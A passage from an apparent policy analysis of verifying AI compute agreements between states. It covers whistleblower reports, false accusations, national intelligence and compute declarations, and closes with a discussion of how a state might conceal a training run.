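A government can send people who will lie for it, such as security officers posing as engineers. It might also leave the staff of the second building off the list of relevant employees. Baker and colleagues propose checking people's publications and social media, testing whether they know what their job requires, and comparing the size of the team with what such work normally needs. They add that an impostor could report the deception. But a trained security officer seems unlikely to do so, and a real engineer who is loyal to the government would pass all these tests.

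An employee may also invent a breach, whether for money, for asylum or at the prompting of a rival government. In about 2000 an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his account to the Security Council in 2003, and he later admitted he had made it up.

Suppose a witness comes forward in 30 per cent of real breaches, and someone makes a false accusation in 3 per cent of cases where the prover complied. An accusation would then lower a verifier's confidence in compliance from 70 per cent to 19 per cent. If large rewards raised the rate of false accusations to 15 per cent, confidence would fall only to 54 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the accusation. Inspectors can check a building's address or a chip's serial number, so a witness who provides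 one is much more useful than one who simply reports cheating.

### Intelligence that a state gathers for itself

A rival state can collect some evidence without the prover's consent by recruiting agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of verification and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

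The prover's government does not control this evidence, so the state that collects it may trust it more than what the prover hands over. Other states have less reason to trust it, especially after the intelligence on Iraq's weapons proved wrong. The collecting state often cannot publish its evidence without exposing an agent or a method. For example, an American official would not say how the government knew which chips DeepSeek had used. Secret intelligence may be enough for a state deciding whether to leave a treaty, but it is less useful for persuading other states to impose sanctions.

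Countries without large intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to report each other's breaches, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. This would fail if both preferred to ignore a breach, because neither would tell other countries about it.

Spying on a data centre also gives the prover reason to fear that its models will be stolen, because an agent who can copy a scheduler's log can probably copy other files. A state might accept satellite surveillance but still treat a break-in to its developer's network as an attack.

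### A declaration that others can contradict

As with North Korea's plutonium, outside evidence is far more damaging when the declaration was specific. Without a declaration, a 42 MW data centre or a sale of 50,000 chips contradicts nothing. Once the developer has declared that it owns 20,000 chips with listed serial numbers, all in one building, either fact can prove it wrong. Baker and colleagues would require companies to declare both the large clusters they own and what they use them for.

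The developer may have seen the public satellite images when it files, but it cannot know which distributor kept a list or which employee will talk. Suppose a state-backed cheat has a 20 per cent chance of exposure through sales records, 15 per cent through images and 25 per cent through staff. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 51 per cent. The share of state-backed cheats that can produce a clean record then falls from 90 to about 46 per cent. A verifier that was initially 70 per cent confident of compliance would be 83 per cent confident after a clean record, instead of 71.

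Outside evidence can also help show whether a government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, since they should normally notice them before a foreign verifier does. If the rival finds the second building first, the government's silence suggests it was complicit, though it might only have been careless.

The percentages in this example assume a cheat that takes no special care to avoid detection. A government that understands the checks would choose the route they are least likely to detect. It could use Huawei chips that no foreign firm sold, put them in an existing data centre with its own power supply, and staff it with a few dozen people who already hold security clearances. Such a run would be slower and more expensive than one on smuggled Nvidia chips, but most of the evidence described here would not reveal it.
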